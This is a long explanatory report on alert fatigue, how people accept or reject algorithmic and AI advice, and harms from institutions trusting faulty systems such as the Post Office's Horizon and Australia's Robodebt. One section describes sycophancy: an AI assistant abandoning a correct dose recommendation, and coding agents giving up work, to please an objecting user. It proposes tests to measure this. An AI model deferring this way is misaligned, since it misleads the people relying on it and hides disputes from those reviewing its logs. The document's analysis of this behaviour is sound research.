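Alert fatigue occurs when people pay less attention to alerts after receiving too many. Hospitals often measure it by the override rate, but that rate also counts alerts that a doctor has read and knows don't apply. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) therefore warns against equating overrides with fatigue or unsafe care.

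Figures from three papers show how much the distinction matters. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers examined overrides of drug interaction alerts in American primary care. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covers alerts about prescriptions for patients with weak kidneys. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* gives approximate figures for interaction alerts in intensive care.

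| Alerts | Override rate | Overrides that seemed appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions, intensive care | 90% | 84% | 14 |
| Interactions, primary care | 60% | 68% | 19 |
| Kidney function, outpatients | 78% | 29% | 55 |

The last column is calculated as if the reviewed overrides were typical of the rest. This is doubtful for primary care, where reviewers sampled only the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates. Even so, the alerts with the highest override rate had the fewest inappropriate overrides. A hospital that ranked these alerts by override rate would start with intensive care, where staff mostly seem to be rejecting minor warnings, and might leave the kidney alerts for later.

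Inappropriate overrides are followed by harm more often than appropriate ones. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review, reports that Wong and colleagues counted 16.5 potential and definite adverse drug events (injuries from medication) per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. The difference was much larger for allergy alerts (11.5 against 0.6) than for dose alerts (17.6 against 11.1). These figures do not prove that heeding the alerts would have prevented the injuries, since patients with more serious alerts may have been at greater risk anyway.

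Counting clicks can overstate or understate how often doctors heed an alert. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* found that many doctors who appeared to accept an alert later placed the same order again. The researchers counted an identical prescription within 48 hours as an override. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025), doctors overrode a blood pressure alert 742 times. In 650 of these cases, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the patient's chart or discuss the matter with the patient. The alert may have prompted some of those steps, but a doctor in a hurry could have picked the first plausible reason on the list.

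Complaints are an unreliable measure too, because a ward with few complaints may have good alerts or staff who stopped relying on them long ago. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), a doctor said that the alerts were so ineffective that nobody relied on them, "so there's no fatigue involved".

### Fewer alerts and stronger interruptions

The best evidence for removing minor alerts comes from nine Dutch intensive care units. *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2024) tested a system that warned only of high-risk drug combinations. The units switched to it one after another in random order. Among 9,887 patients, those treated after the switch received 26.2 high-risk combinations per 1,000 drug administrations, compared with 35.6 before it. The estimated decrease was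 smaller after adjustment for differences between units and patients, at 12 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 18 per cent).

Only five of the nine units had interaction alerts before the trial. The other four received more alerts under the new system, so the 12 per cent combines the effects of removing minor alerts and introducing important ones. The result still supports warning only of serious risks. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* also reports that the change was accompanied by shorter stays in intensive care and better monitoring of the dangerous combinations that doctors still prescribed.

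Few studies of prescribing alerts measure what happens to patients. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies, and 58 found that alerts improved prescribing. Only 10 or 11 reported patient outcomes (the review gives both counts), and seven of those found a benefit. Prescribing improved in 50 of the 56 non-randomised studies but in only 8 of the 13 randomised trials, so weaker study designs may have made alerts look more effective than they are.

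Alerts that interrupt people can change their behaviour, at least for a specific task. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (2025), a randomised trial, found that clinicians decided to screen patients 18 times as often with alerts that interrupted them as with alerts that did not. Clinicians documented a risk assessment in 22 per cent of the encounters with interrupting alerts, up from 8 per cent in the same clinics the year before. The trial measured screening, which is only one step towards preventing suicide.

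An alert can also change prescriptions as intended and still put patients at risk. Bell and colleagues describe a trial of an alert that made it very hard to prescribe warfarin, a blood thinner, together with a certain antibiotic. Doctors prescribed the two drugs together less often, but some patients who needed the antibiotic got it late, and some were taken off warfarin by mistake. The researchers ended the trial early. An alert that blocks an order therefore needs a quick way for prescribers to override it when a patient is an exception.

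Software can also filter alerts based on how each doctor has responded to past ones. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) reports that single-site studies have found this feasible, along with grading alerts and requiring a justification for overriding severe ones. But if a doctor wrongly dismisses kidney alerts, the software will learn to hide them.

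### How trust falls and recovers

Trust usually takes longer to recover than to fall. In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray studied people running a simulated pasteurisation plant. Their trust dropped when a pump developed a fault, then recovered gradually over later trials.

Staff who ignore alerts take even longer to learn that a system has improved. Suppose engineers raise the share of alerts that are true from 16 to 50 per cent. A nurse who hasn't been told can infer the change only from outcomes. Each true alert multiplies the odds that the system has improved by about 3.1 (0.50 / 0.16), and each false one multiplies them by about 0.6 (0.50 / 0.84). If she starts at even odds, she needs the outcomes of about ten alerts, on average, to reach 20 to 1. But if she responds to only 16 per cent of alerts and never hears about the others, she will need about 60 alerts to collect those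 ten outcomes. Telling staff what happened after the alerts they ignored would shorten this delay.

A run of correct performance is the most direct evidence that an alert system has improved, but the run has to include events that should trigger an alert. In the hospital example, a broken system that never sounded an alert would be right in the 99 per cent of cases without such an event.

An explanation can work faster if it covers when errors occur. Suppose that 300 of the 495 false alarms in the first system happen while the patient is moving, but only 10 of the 95 true alerts do. A nurse who knows this can look closely at the other 280 alerts, 85 of which (30 per cent) are true. She should still check the alerts that occur during movement, because 10 of them are true. An explanation that only describes how the algorithm works would not help her distinguish true alerts from false ones.

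An apology doesn't help her judge the next alert. It might persuade her to rely on the system again, which is useful if the engineers have fixed the problem but dangerous if they haven't. This ranking is inferred from the information each remedy provides, so a team that wants to know which works best with its own staff would need to compare them directly.

The comparison should measure whether people respond to more true alerts and fewer false ones, not just whether their trust ratings rise. In *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, Wiczorek and Manzey point out that research had failed to confirm the common assumption that reliability affects behaviour through trust.

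### Setting and reviewing an alert

1. **Estimate how common the event is.** The team can first run the alert silently, recording when it would have sounded. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* (2026) describes an alert that ran silently 3,137 times before it went live. The share of patients who received the best antibiotic treatment then rose from 7 to 30 per cent. The team also has to examine a sample of silent cases to find missed events. If it finds 10 events in 1,000 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.8 per cent. For the first system in the hospital example, this means that between 9 and 26 per cent of alerts would be true.

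2. **Set the threshold by the cost of each error.** Moving from the first system to the second adds 4 true alerts and 495 false ones, or about 124 false alarms for each additional event. If a false alarm costs one minute, the change is worthwhile only if catching an event is worth more than 124 minutes of staff time. This calculation assumes that people check every alert, so the team should also measure whether the response rate falls.

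3. **Show how likely the event is.** Suppose the first system divides its 590 alerts into 130 red ones, of which 70 are true, and 460 amber ones, of which 25 are true. If people match their responses to these rates, they will act on about 39 events instead of 15. They will still respond to only 95 alerts in total, but more of those will be red. The colours have to reflect measured rates. *Biosensors in precision livestock farming in dairy production* (2026) gives similar advice for alerts about cows: use levels of confidence, and tell farmers how many alerts to expect at the actual rate of disease.

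4. **Review a sample of overrides.** Someone who knows the work should judge whether each was justified, whether the person placed the same order again later, and what happened to the patient. The sample should include accepted alerts, because people can also accept bad advice. The team should record how many alerts each person receives, since a few people may get most of them. In the kidney study, 40 of the 584 prescribers triggered almost half the alerts and overrode 90.5 per cent of them.

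5. **Retire alerts that change no decision.** The surest test is to silence an alert for a randomly chosen half of the staff and compare what the two halves do. If their decisions are the same, the alert only takes up time. The team should first check for a fault, however. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes a hospital admission alert that also fired when an outpatient clinician opened the patient's record. Correcting the trigger would keep the alert for the people who need it. For a rare but catastrophic event, the comparison may be too small to show a benefit, and the team should also consider whether the alert interferes with others, as the competing warnings did on the 737 MAX.

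## Helping people weigh advice they disagree with

Unlike an alert, which directs a person's attention, advice proposes a decision, and the person may already have decided differently. Someone who disagrees with advice can err by rejecting it when it is correct or accepting it when it is wrong. The acceptance rate, the share of advice that people follow, is easy to log but doesn't measure how often either error occurs.

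Suppose a program gives each of two doctors 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 80 are correct.

| | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted | 78 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 2 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Acceptance rate | 80% | 80% |
| Correct final decisions | 96 | 68 |

Doctor A can tell good recommendations from bad ones, while Doctor B accepts four out of five of either kind. If 80 out of 100 recommendations are good, Doctor B makes 68 correct decisions. She would make 74 if she accepted nine out of ten of each kind, and 80 if she accepted everything unread. Her results can therefore improve without her getting any better at judging recommendations.

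If both mistakes do equal harm, a measure that makes people accept more advice is worthwhile when

p × (fall in the share of correct advice rejected) > (1 − p) × (rise in the share of wrong advice accepted)

where p is the share of advice that is correct. At p = 0.8, a measure that rescues one correct recommendation in ten pays off unless people also accept more than four in ten additional wrong ones. At p = 0.5, the limit is one in ten. To estimate these shares, someone has to establish which advice was correct in a sample of cases, including cases where nobody objected.

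### After a visible mistake

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to choose a human forecaster over a better algorithm. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked participants to choose whether their pay would depend on the future forecasts of an algorithm or of a person. Those who had watched the algorithm perform were less confident in it and chose it less often, even if they had seen it outperform the human. The researchers attribute this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after the same mistake.

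This puts even a good algorithm at a disadvantage. If it is right 80 per cent of the time, someone who watches ten forecasts has an 89 per cent chance of seeing at least one error. But the finding concerns only what people do after seeing errors. In *Algorithm appreciation: People prefer algorithmic to human judgment*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) complain that others have cited an influential paper on this effect as if it showed how often people use algorithms in general.

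One remedy is to let people change the algorithm's output a little. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), participants in three studies chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm built by experts, with money at stake. They were willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify it, even slightly.

Letting people slightly adjust an algorithm's forecasts can add little error. Suppose the algorithm misses by 15 points on average and the person by 20. If the person may change each forecast by at most 2 points, the average miss can't exceed 17, which is still better than the person's own. But when the algorithm misses by 50 points, a 2-point change leaves the forecast at least 48 points off. Allowing small changes therefore helps keep people from rejecting good advice but does little to correct bad advice. It also doesn't suit yes-or-no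 decisions, such as whether to operate.

### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

People may also reject advice because the machine solves problems differently from them. Westin (2017) tested this in *Strategic Conformance* with sixteen air traffic controllers from the Shannon centre in Ireland. The controllers first resolved simulated conflicts between aircraft by hand. Two weeks after that session ended, they saw the same conflicts with the map rotated and the waypoints renamed, along with advice they believed was automated. Half of the advice replayed their own solutions, and the other half came from colleagues who had solved the same conflict in a different but workable way. The controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each proposal.

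| | Own solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |

The controllers said afterwards that they had not recognised the replays. The procedure gives 16 proposals per controller, or 256 in all, but the results give 512, and only 512 fits the percentages.

Every proposal would have resolved the conflict, so every proposal the controllers rejected was workable. An unfamiliar strategy explains at most the 18-point difference. The controllers also rejected a quarter of their own solutions, so an organisation should not expect people to accept all correct advice, even when it matches what they would do themselves.

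Westin investigated two possible reasons for these self-rejections. In a later experiment, five controllers received advice that supposedly came from either a colleague or a machine. They said they slightly preferred the human adviser, but their decisions did not reflect this. In the manual solutions, controllers were consistent in broad choices, such as whether to send one aircraft in front of or behind another, but not in details such as turning left or right. A replay specified those details too, so controllers may have rejected advice even when they agreed with its general plan.

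Acceptance was also higher in heavy traffic (74.6 per cent, against 57.0 in light traffic). Westin suggests that time pressure kept controllers from evaluating the advice fully. If so, acceptance rose because controllers checked less, and it would have risen for bad advice too.

The experiment included no bad advice, which limits its use as a guide to design. An assistant that imitates a person's strategy will repeat some of that person's mistakes, and the person is unlikely to catch them. Westin warns that people can come to trust such a system regardless of how reliable it is. He sees the greatest benefit from imitation when an organisation is introducing a new system.

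### Why the pair often loses to its stronger half

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for generative AI with 1,955 results from 420 papers. Both use Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

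| Person and AI together, compared with | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Whichever of the two is better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

In a 2024 analysis, advice from AI helped people on average, but the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. Most of the systems in that analysis were not generative, so their absolute performance is out of date. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the deficit did not appear when the analysis covered only studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have meant that it was disappearing. However, a newer set of studies, which hardly overlaps with the older one, shows the deficit again.

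A small part of the deficit may arise because choosing the higher of two measured averages favours whichever one chance raised. If a person and an AI were equally good, and researchers measured each in a sample of 50, the higher average would exceed the true one by about 0.08 standard deviations. That is too little to explain −0.35, and the effect vanishes when one side is clearly better. The 2026 figure is also weakened because only 171 results included the AI working alone, AI agents found and coded the papers, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage.

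In the 2024 analysis, pairs did better than both of their members (+0.46) when the person was better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone (−0.54) when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one set of experiments. The AI was equally accurate in both. The last two rows of the table are estimates that assume people and AI made their mistakes independently, and they cover only the cases in which exactly one of them was right.

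| | Fake hotel reviews | Bird pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 55% | 81% |
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| People with AI | 69% | 90% |
| Such cases the pair settled correctly | 60% | 86% |
| Such cases settled correctly by always siding with the stronger party | 69% | 61% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The estimates fit this. People who knew birds settled far more disputes correctly than any fixed rule would have. With the hotel reviews, the pair would have done better if the person had followed the AI every time.

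Wrong advice can mislead even experts. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent when a supposed AI gave incorrect suggestions. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. The practical effect depends on how often the AI is wrong. If it is wrong on 5 per cent of scans, a 45-point fall on those scans lowers overall accuracy by 2.25 points, and the AI still helps overall if it raises accuracy on the other scans by more than 2.4 points. In another experiment described in the paper, recruiters given a better AI read résumés less carefully and did worse than recruiters given a deliberately imperfect one.

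In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) measured both mistakes in the same people. They ran 24 quiz matches with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents, built on now-old models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5. On some questions, a team of people agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two agents, then gave a final answer. The teams missed 3.9 per cent of their opportunities to adopt a correct suggestion, and wrong suggestions misled them in 1.7 per cent of cases. They also reached the right answer in 5.5 per cent of cases where neither the people nor the AI had it at first. Their error rate fell from 28 to 18 per cent over successive rounds, so practice with the same kind of partner may itself be a remedy.

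### What the remedies do and what they cost

| Remedy | Which mistake it reduces | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Rejecting correct advice, but it may increase acceptance of wrong advice | Reading time in each case |
| Stated confidence | Both, if it is accurate in disputed cases | A glance |
| Deciding before seeing the advice | Accepting wrong advice, but it may increase rejection of correct advice | A full unaided decision |
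| Feedback on cue weights | Both, if it includes the true outcomes | A session between cases |
| Structured discussion | Possibly both | Minutes per dispute |

In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor stated confidence made a significant difference, but in 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI when it gave an explanation. They call this analysis exploratory because studies with explanations may differ from the others in other ways. They also measured the gain against people working alone, so Doctor B would show a gain just by accepting more advice from a program that is mostly correct.

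An explanation's content may matter more than its presence. In the quiz matches, explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped people abandon wrong answers 12 per cent more often. But the features that players trusted, such as quotations, were not the ones that predicted a correct answer. Mirsky and colleagues add that a fluent rationale can increase acceptance of a recommendation without giving its real basis. It makes sense to show explanations mainly in disputes, because reading them takes time. If 100 of 1,000 cases are disputed, reading explanations for only those takes 50 minutes at 30 seconds each, compared with more than eight hours for all 1,000.

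Checking an agent's stated confidence takes almost no time, but it can fail to help when people need it most. When players and agents disagreed, choosing the answer by the agent's confidence worked little better than chance. For example, when asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine, one agent answered carbon with 93 per cent confidence, while another correctly answered nitrogen with 87 per cent.

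Even perfect calibration would not solve the problem that Gor and colleagues blame on poor calibration. Suppose an AI gives 100 yes-or-no answers with 90 per cent confidence, and 90 of them are right. A person working alone gets 85 of those 90 cases right, and 8 of the other 10. The two disagree in 13 cases, and the AI is right in only 5 of them, or 38 per cent. Most of the AI's correct answers are on easy cases, which the person also gets right, so no dispute arises. A more useful display would show how often the AI has been right when people disagreed with it.

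People who decide before seeing the advice have a judgment of their own to compare with it, but they may then defend that judgment. When one of the two agents repeated a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other agent's correct suggestion 64.5 per cent of the time. Every team in the tournament answered first, so we can't tell from the matches how the players would have done if they had seen the advice first. Still, recording first answers reveals which mistake people make, and an organisation can learn this by requiring them in a random sample of cases. Answering first adds little time for a radiologist who would have read the scan anyway, but a lot for someone who uses the program to avoid doing the work twice.

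Feedback on cue weights, which the lens model can estimate, shows both sides how strongly each relies on each piece of evidence. Matthews and colleagues recommend it for technical disputes and mention averaging the two sets of weights as a possible compromise. Averaging can cause errors, however. Suppose the fraud analyst and the program described earlier, whose weights were opposite, both adopt 0.5 for each sign. An email with a forged address and flawless language, which the analyst had been catching, would then score exactly 0.5 and get through because its score is not above the threshold. Feedback should therefore include which emails turned out to be fraudulent, so that the weights become more accurate as well as more alike.

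Some disputes cannot be settled by compromise. If an intelligence analyst and an AI explain the same events differently, they need to find out which explanation the evidence supports. Matthews and colleagues point to techniques that American intelligence agencies already use, such as assigning someone to argue the opposite case. Mirsky and colleagues propose formal rules for such exchanges, including which moves each side may make, what it has committed itself to, and when the discussion ends. A language model could extract the arguments from ordinary text, but the conclusion would be only as reliable as that extraction. Structured discussion is slow and remains a proposal with little evidence behind it, so it belongs in important decisions that can wait. The Shannon controllers usually answered within 5 or 6 seconds, which is too little time for it.

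Dividing the work can avoid some of these disputes. In the 2026 analysis, pairs in which people and AI handled different parts of the task did better, compared both with people alone and with the better of the two. This finding is exploratory too, and the 2024 analysis contained only three such experiments.

### When the machine gives way

A dispute can also end because the machine stops disagreeing. This can result from sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Suppose an assistant recommends a dose of 10 milligrams, the doctor objects, and the assistant changes its recommendation to 5, which the doctor accepts. The log shows accepted advice and a resolved dispute, although nobody has established which dose is right. If 10 was correct, the doctor has rejected correct advice, but the log doesn't record an override.

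An assistant is sometimes right to give way when a user objects, because the objection is evidence that its answer is wrong. Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. The user objects to 80 of the correct answers and 120 of the wrong ones, and in those 120 cases the user has the right answer in mind.

| How the assistant responds to objections | Correct answers afterwards |
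|---|---|
| It never changes its answer | 800 |
| It always gives way | 840 |
| It abandons 30% of its correct answers and 90% of its wrong ones | 884 |

An assistant that always defers to the user does better here than one that never defers, but its judgment has no effect on how disputes are settled, even when the user is wrong. The third assistant is better because it defers more often when it is wrong than when it is right.

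Mirsky and colleagues warn that sycophancy can reinforce agreement in place of useful correction. Ordinary logs are a poor way to measure sycophancy. In the logs that Tang and colleagues analysed, coding agents changed their work after an objection, but the logs don't show how often an agent gave up correct work to please a mistaken developer.

A team can use questions whose answers it knows to measure how often a model abandons correct answers when challenged and how often it corrects wrong ones. After each correct answer, a tester objects, sometimes without a reason and sometimes with a plausible but false one. After each wrong answer, the tester objects and correctly explains what is wrong. If the model abandons 20 of 100 correct answers, the true rate probably lies between 13 and 29 per cent. The team should repeat the test after every upgrade.

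The system should also keep the assistant's original answer visible and require the assistant to state which new fact or error justifies any change. A user who wants an independent opinion can ask the question in a new conversation without revealing which answer they prefer. Neither precaution guarantees a correct answer, but both make it harder to mistake the assistant giving in to the user for real agreement.

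### Tool or teammate

Talking to a machine in ordinary language can change what people think a dispute is about. Matthews and colleagues propose that people handle disputes with a machine according to their mental model of it, meaning what they think it is and how they expect it to behave. Someone who sees it as an advanced tool treats a disagreement as a technical question about evidence and method. Someone who sees it as a teammate may also ask what it is trying to do, whether it respects their role, and whether it is being obstructive. Technical evidence can settle the first kind of dispute, but resolving the second also requires trust in the machine's intentions.

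The theory may explain algorithm aversion. People may expect a tool to work almost perfectly, so even an occasional failure damages their trust, whereas they expect a colleague to make mistakes. The theory also suggests that a friendly machine could cause the opposite mistake, because people who view a teammate too positively may accept its statements uncritically and see no need to discuss them.

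| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Humanlike speech and appearance make people treat a machine more like a person | A large body of research |
| People's trust in a robot's physical tests differs from their trust in its reading of human behaviour | A questionnaire and a follow-up study |
| Dialogue can make people less willing to compromise with a machine | One experiment, with an explanation proposed afterwards |
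| Seeing a machine as a teammate makes people reason in stories and take disputes personally | Conjecture |
| Matching the machine's style to the user's mental model will improve decisions | Conjecture |

The questionnaire described 20 security scenarios. In half, a robot analysed physical evidence such as chemical traces, and in the other half it judged psychological signs such as an aggressive posture. Answers formed two related but distinct groups. In the follow-up, trust in the robot's psychological judgments predicted trust in a security robot better when that robot assessed people's behaviour than when it used physical measurements. This shows that people distinguish between kinds of machine judgment, but it doesn't show that they argue about them differently.

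The experiment in which dialogue with a robot backfired is the closest test of the theory, but its result has other possible explanations. Participants who talked to the robot also heard more of its case against them, which could irritate someone who saw it purely as a tool. In other settings, where the robot cooperated, hearing its "inner speech" had positive effects. Matthews and colleagues acknowledge that evidence is lacking on how mental models shape reasoning and conflict, that cause and effect may run in either direction, and that no standard scale separates trust in a machine's competence from trust in its intentions. They also say the theory can't yet support specific design recommendations.

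A better test would describe the same machine to some people as a tool and to others as a teammate, let half of each group talk to it, and make its advice wrong in a known share of cases. Researchers could then measure trust and also count how often people followed wrong advice or rejected correct advice. These counts matter because Westin's five controllers said they preferred one adviser over another, but their decisions did not reflect that preference.

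### How an organisation's rules shape doubt

Users learn when to question a machine partly from their employer. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares two American air defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both can track an aircraft or missile, classify it as friendly or hostile, and fire with or without a person's approval.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, partly because crews have very little time to respond to a ballistic missile. Critics said training consisted of rote drills and gave crews little practice in judgment. In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot was involved in three friendly fire incidents, two of which involved coalition aircraft and killed three people. In some of the incidents, the system misidentified the target and a person confirmed the engagement. An approval step adds little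 protection if the organisation has taught people to react quickly and trust the system.

The Navy gave people a larger role. Several qualified sailors help identify a contact, even when Aegis could do it automatically, and a 1991 training manual warned that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft might malfunction. But people can also reject correct information. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. They were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship the year before.

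Kahn and colleagues conclude that organisational policy can push people towards either mistake. The Patriot case supports this fairly well, since the guidance came before the incidents and investigators criticised the training and operating rules. The link is weaker for the Vincennes because the manual appeared three years after the shootdown, so it can't show what that crew had learned. Extreme stress, rather than a general distrust of Aegis, may explain the misreading. The manual also told crews to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and the correct identification signal did not arrive, so doubting the equipment did not necessarily make them slower to fire.

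A rule telling crews to trust the system more, or to trust it less, would have helped with one of these failures and made the other worse. A more specific rule could require a second person to read the altitude aloud twice, a few seconds apart, before anyone describes an aircraft as descending. This would take little time and might have exposed the error on the Vincennes. For the Patriot failure, the person who approves an engagement would need evidence that doesn't come from the system's own classification, such as a report of friendly flights in the area. As in surprise training for pilots, exercises should mix cases where the system is wrong with cases where it is right.

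## Providing an appeal for people who cannot overrule the machine

A pilot can disconnect a program, and a doctor can override a recommendation. A benefit claimant, or a shopkeeper whose accounts run on someone else's computer, usually can't overrule the machine, because an institution decides whether to accept its output. Once the institution adopts that output as its own position, the person is in a dispute with a ministry or a prosecutor, who can use the output to demand money or bring charges. To win, the person has to disprove a record they cannot inspect.

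The dispute also becomes harder to see. A doctor's ten overrides of a dosing program all appear in one log, but if a computer makes one error against each of ten people, ten officials may each open a file and find one person who blames the computer. Run length can reveal a lasting dispute between one person and one machine, but here it would be one in every file.

### The Post Office and Horizon

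In 1999 the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed operators called subpostmasters ran most branches. Their standard contract had long made them liable for losses caused by their own negligence, carelessness or error. Horizon calculated how much cash and stock a branch should hold, and if the subpostmaster counted less, the accounts showed a shortfall.

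Some of the shortfalls Horizon showed were of money that had never existed. Mr Justice Fraser described an example from Dalmellington in Scotland in his High Court judgment of December 2019 on Horizon's reliability. In 2015, an operator there recorded the arrival of £8,000 in cash, and when the screen did not clear, she pressed the key again. Horizon recorded four deliveries, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short. Fujitsu traced 112 such incidents at 88 branches over about five years.

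According to Fraser's earlier judgment, of March 2019, an operator with a shortfall at the end of an accounting period could pay it or agree to owe it. Horizon offered no way to record a dispute, and she had to accept the figure before she could begin the next period. She could ring a helpline, but the Post Office generally treated the amount as a debt unless she could show otherwise, whatever the contract required.

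The Post Office also prosecuted operators in its own name, so one organisation claimed the money, investigated the loss and brought the charge. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports that around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015. Some pleaded guilty to false accounting because they had signed off figures that did not match their cash.

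The courts that convicted operators did not see important evidence. In 2010 staff from the Post Office and Fujitsu discussed a bug that had affected about 60 branches, and noted that news of it might affect cases in which operators disputed Horizon's figures. In July 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had been its expert witness had known about bugs and not disclosed them. The people already convicted did not see this advice until 2020.

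The pattern emerged because operators found each other. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports that the magazine published the stories of seven operators in May 2009 and operators formed an action group that September. The Post Office later hired the forensic investigators Second Sight, then dismissed them in 2015. It spent more than £100 million fighting the operators in court.

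The 555 people who sued together obtained Fujitsu's internal records of known errors, which a lone defendant had not. These records enabled Fraser to find that the early version of Horizon was "not remotely robust", that bugs had repeatedly produced false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts without the operator's knowledge. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. Parliament quashed most of the others by statute in 2024, and The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026) gives a total of 611 under that Act.

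A public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published its first volume, on the human harm and the compensation, in July 2025. Williams found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves as a result. The other five volumes will cover the history. In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, Williams (2026) wrote in July 2026 that he was "some months away" from finishing, partly because anyone he criticises has a right to respond first. For now, the court judgments remain the most reliable account of how the false shortfalls led to convictions.

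By 30 September 2026, the compensation schemes had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 people, or roughly £124,000 each, and had settled 87 per cent of claims, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. Of the £1,666 million paid by 31 July, £1,026 million went through the scheme for shortfalls, which does not depend on a conviction (*Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026*, 2026). A count of wrongful prosecutions therefore leaves out most of the people Horizon harmed.

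### One fault in 10,000 branch-days

A system can be almost always right and still produce a steady supply of false accusations. Suppose a network has 10,000 branches, each open 300 days a year, and the computer invents one shortfall per 10,000 branch-days:

10,000 branches × 300 days × 1/10,000 = 300 false shortfalls a year

Like the earlier stall sensor, a machine with a low fault rate can still be wrong in at least half of disputes. If false shortfalls and real losses of similar size each occur once per 10,000 branch-days, half of the disputed shortfalls are the computer's fault.

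Such a fault is very hard to detect from a single branch. Each operator can expect an average of 0.03 false shortfalls a year. Over ten years, 74 per cent of operators will see none, and fewer than 4 per cent will see two or more. Most operators could truthfully say the system had always worked for them, so an operator who complains looks careless or dishonest.

An individual investigator at head office would find a rise in disputes nearly as hard to see. If 30 investigators share the 300 disputes a year, each gets fewer than one a month. If a software update doubles the rate, an investigator's average caseload rises from 0.8 to 1.7 a month, which could easily be chance. In a single central register, the monthly count rises from 25 to 50. If disputes arise independently, a count of 25 normally varies by about 5 either way, so 50 would clearly show that the rate had risen.

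### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a flawed calculation that was simple enough to do by hand. Welfare payments depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but tax records often gave only the total an employer had paid over a longer period, up to a year. Between 2015 and 2019, the Department of Human Services spread these totals evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with the income people had declared.

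Suppose someone earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half a year, loses the job, and lives on benefits for the other half.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | 2,000 | 0 |
| Income that the person had to declare | none, as no benefit was paid | 0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Apparent undeclared income | none | 13,000 |

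For example, under a simplified rule, a benefit of 500 dollars a fortnight falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above 100. An income of 1,000 dollars a fortnight cuts the benefit by 450 dollars, so over 13 fortnights the person appears to owe 5,850 dollars but actually owes nothing. The department often added a 10 per cent penalty, which would bring the bill to 6,435 dollars.

People who received benefits all year could also get a false debt. Someone who earns 2,000 dollars in one fortnight and nothing in the next should lose one whole payment of 500 dollars. Averaging the income gives 1,000 dollars per fortnight, which reduces each payment by 450 dollars, for a total of 900. Using the annual total more carefully cannot prevent this error, because the total does not show when the person earned the money.

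Averaging does no harm if it is used only to decide whom to contact. Had the department used the 13,000 dollars that way, a few payslips would have closed the case. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 and traced the choices that turned the discrepancy into a debt. Officials had previously obtained pay records from employers in many such cases. Under Robodebt they largely left it to recipients to find the records, some of them years old, and if a recipient didn't reply or couldn't find them, the department kept the average. To recover the debts, it hired debt collectors and took people's tax refunds.

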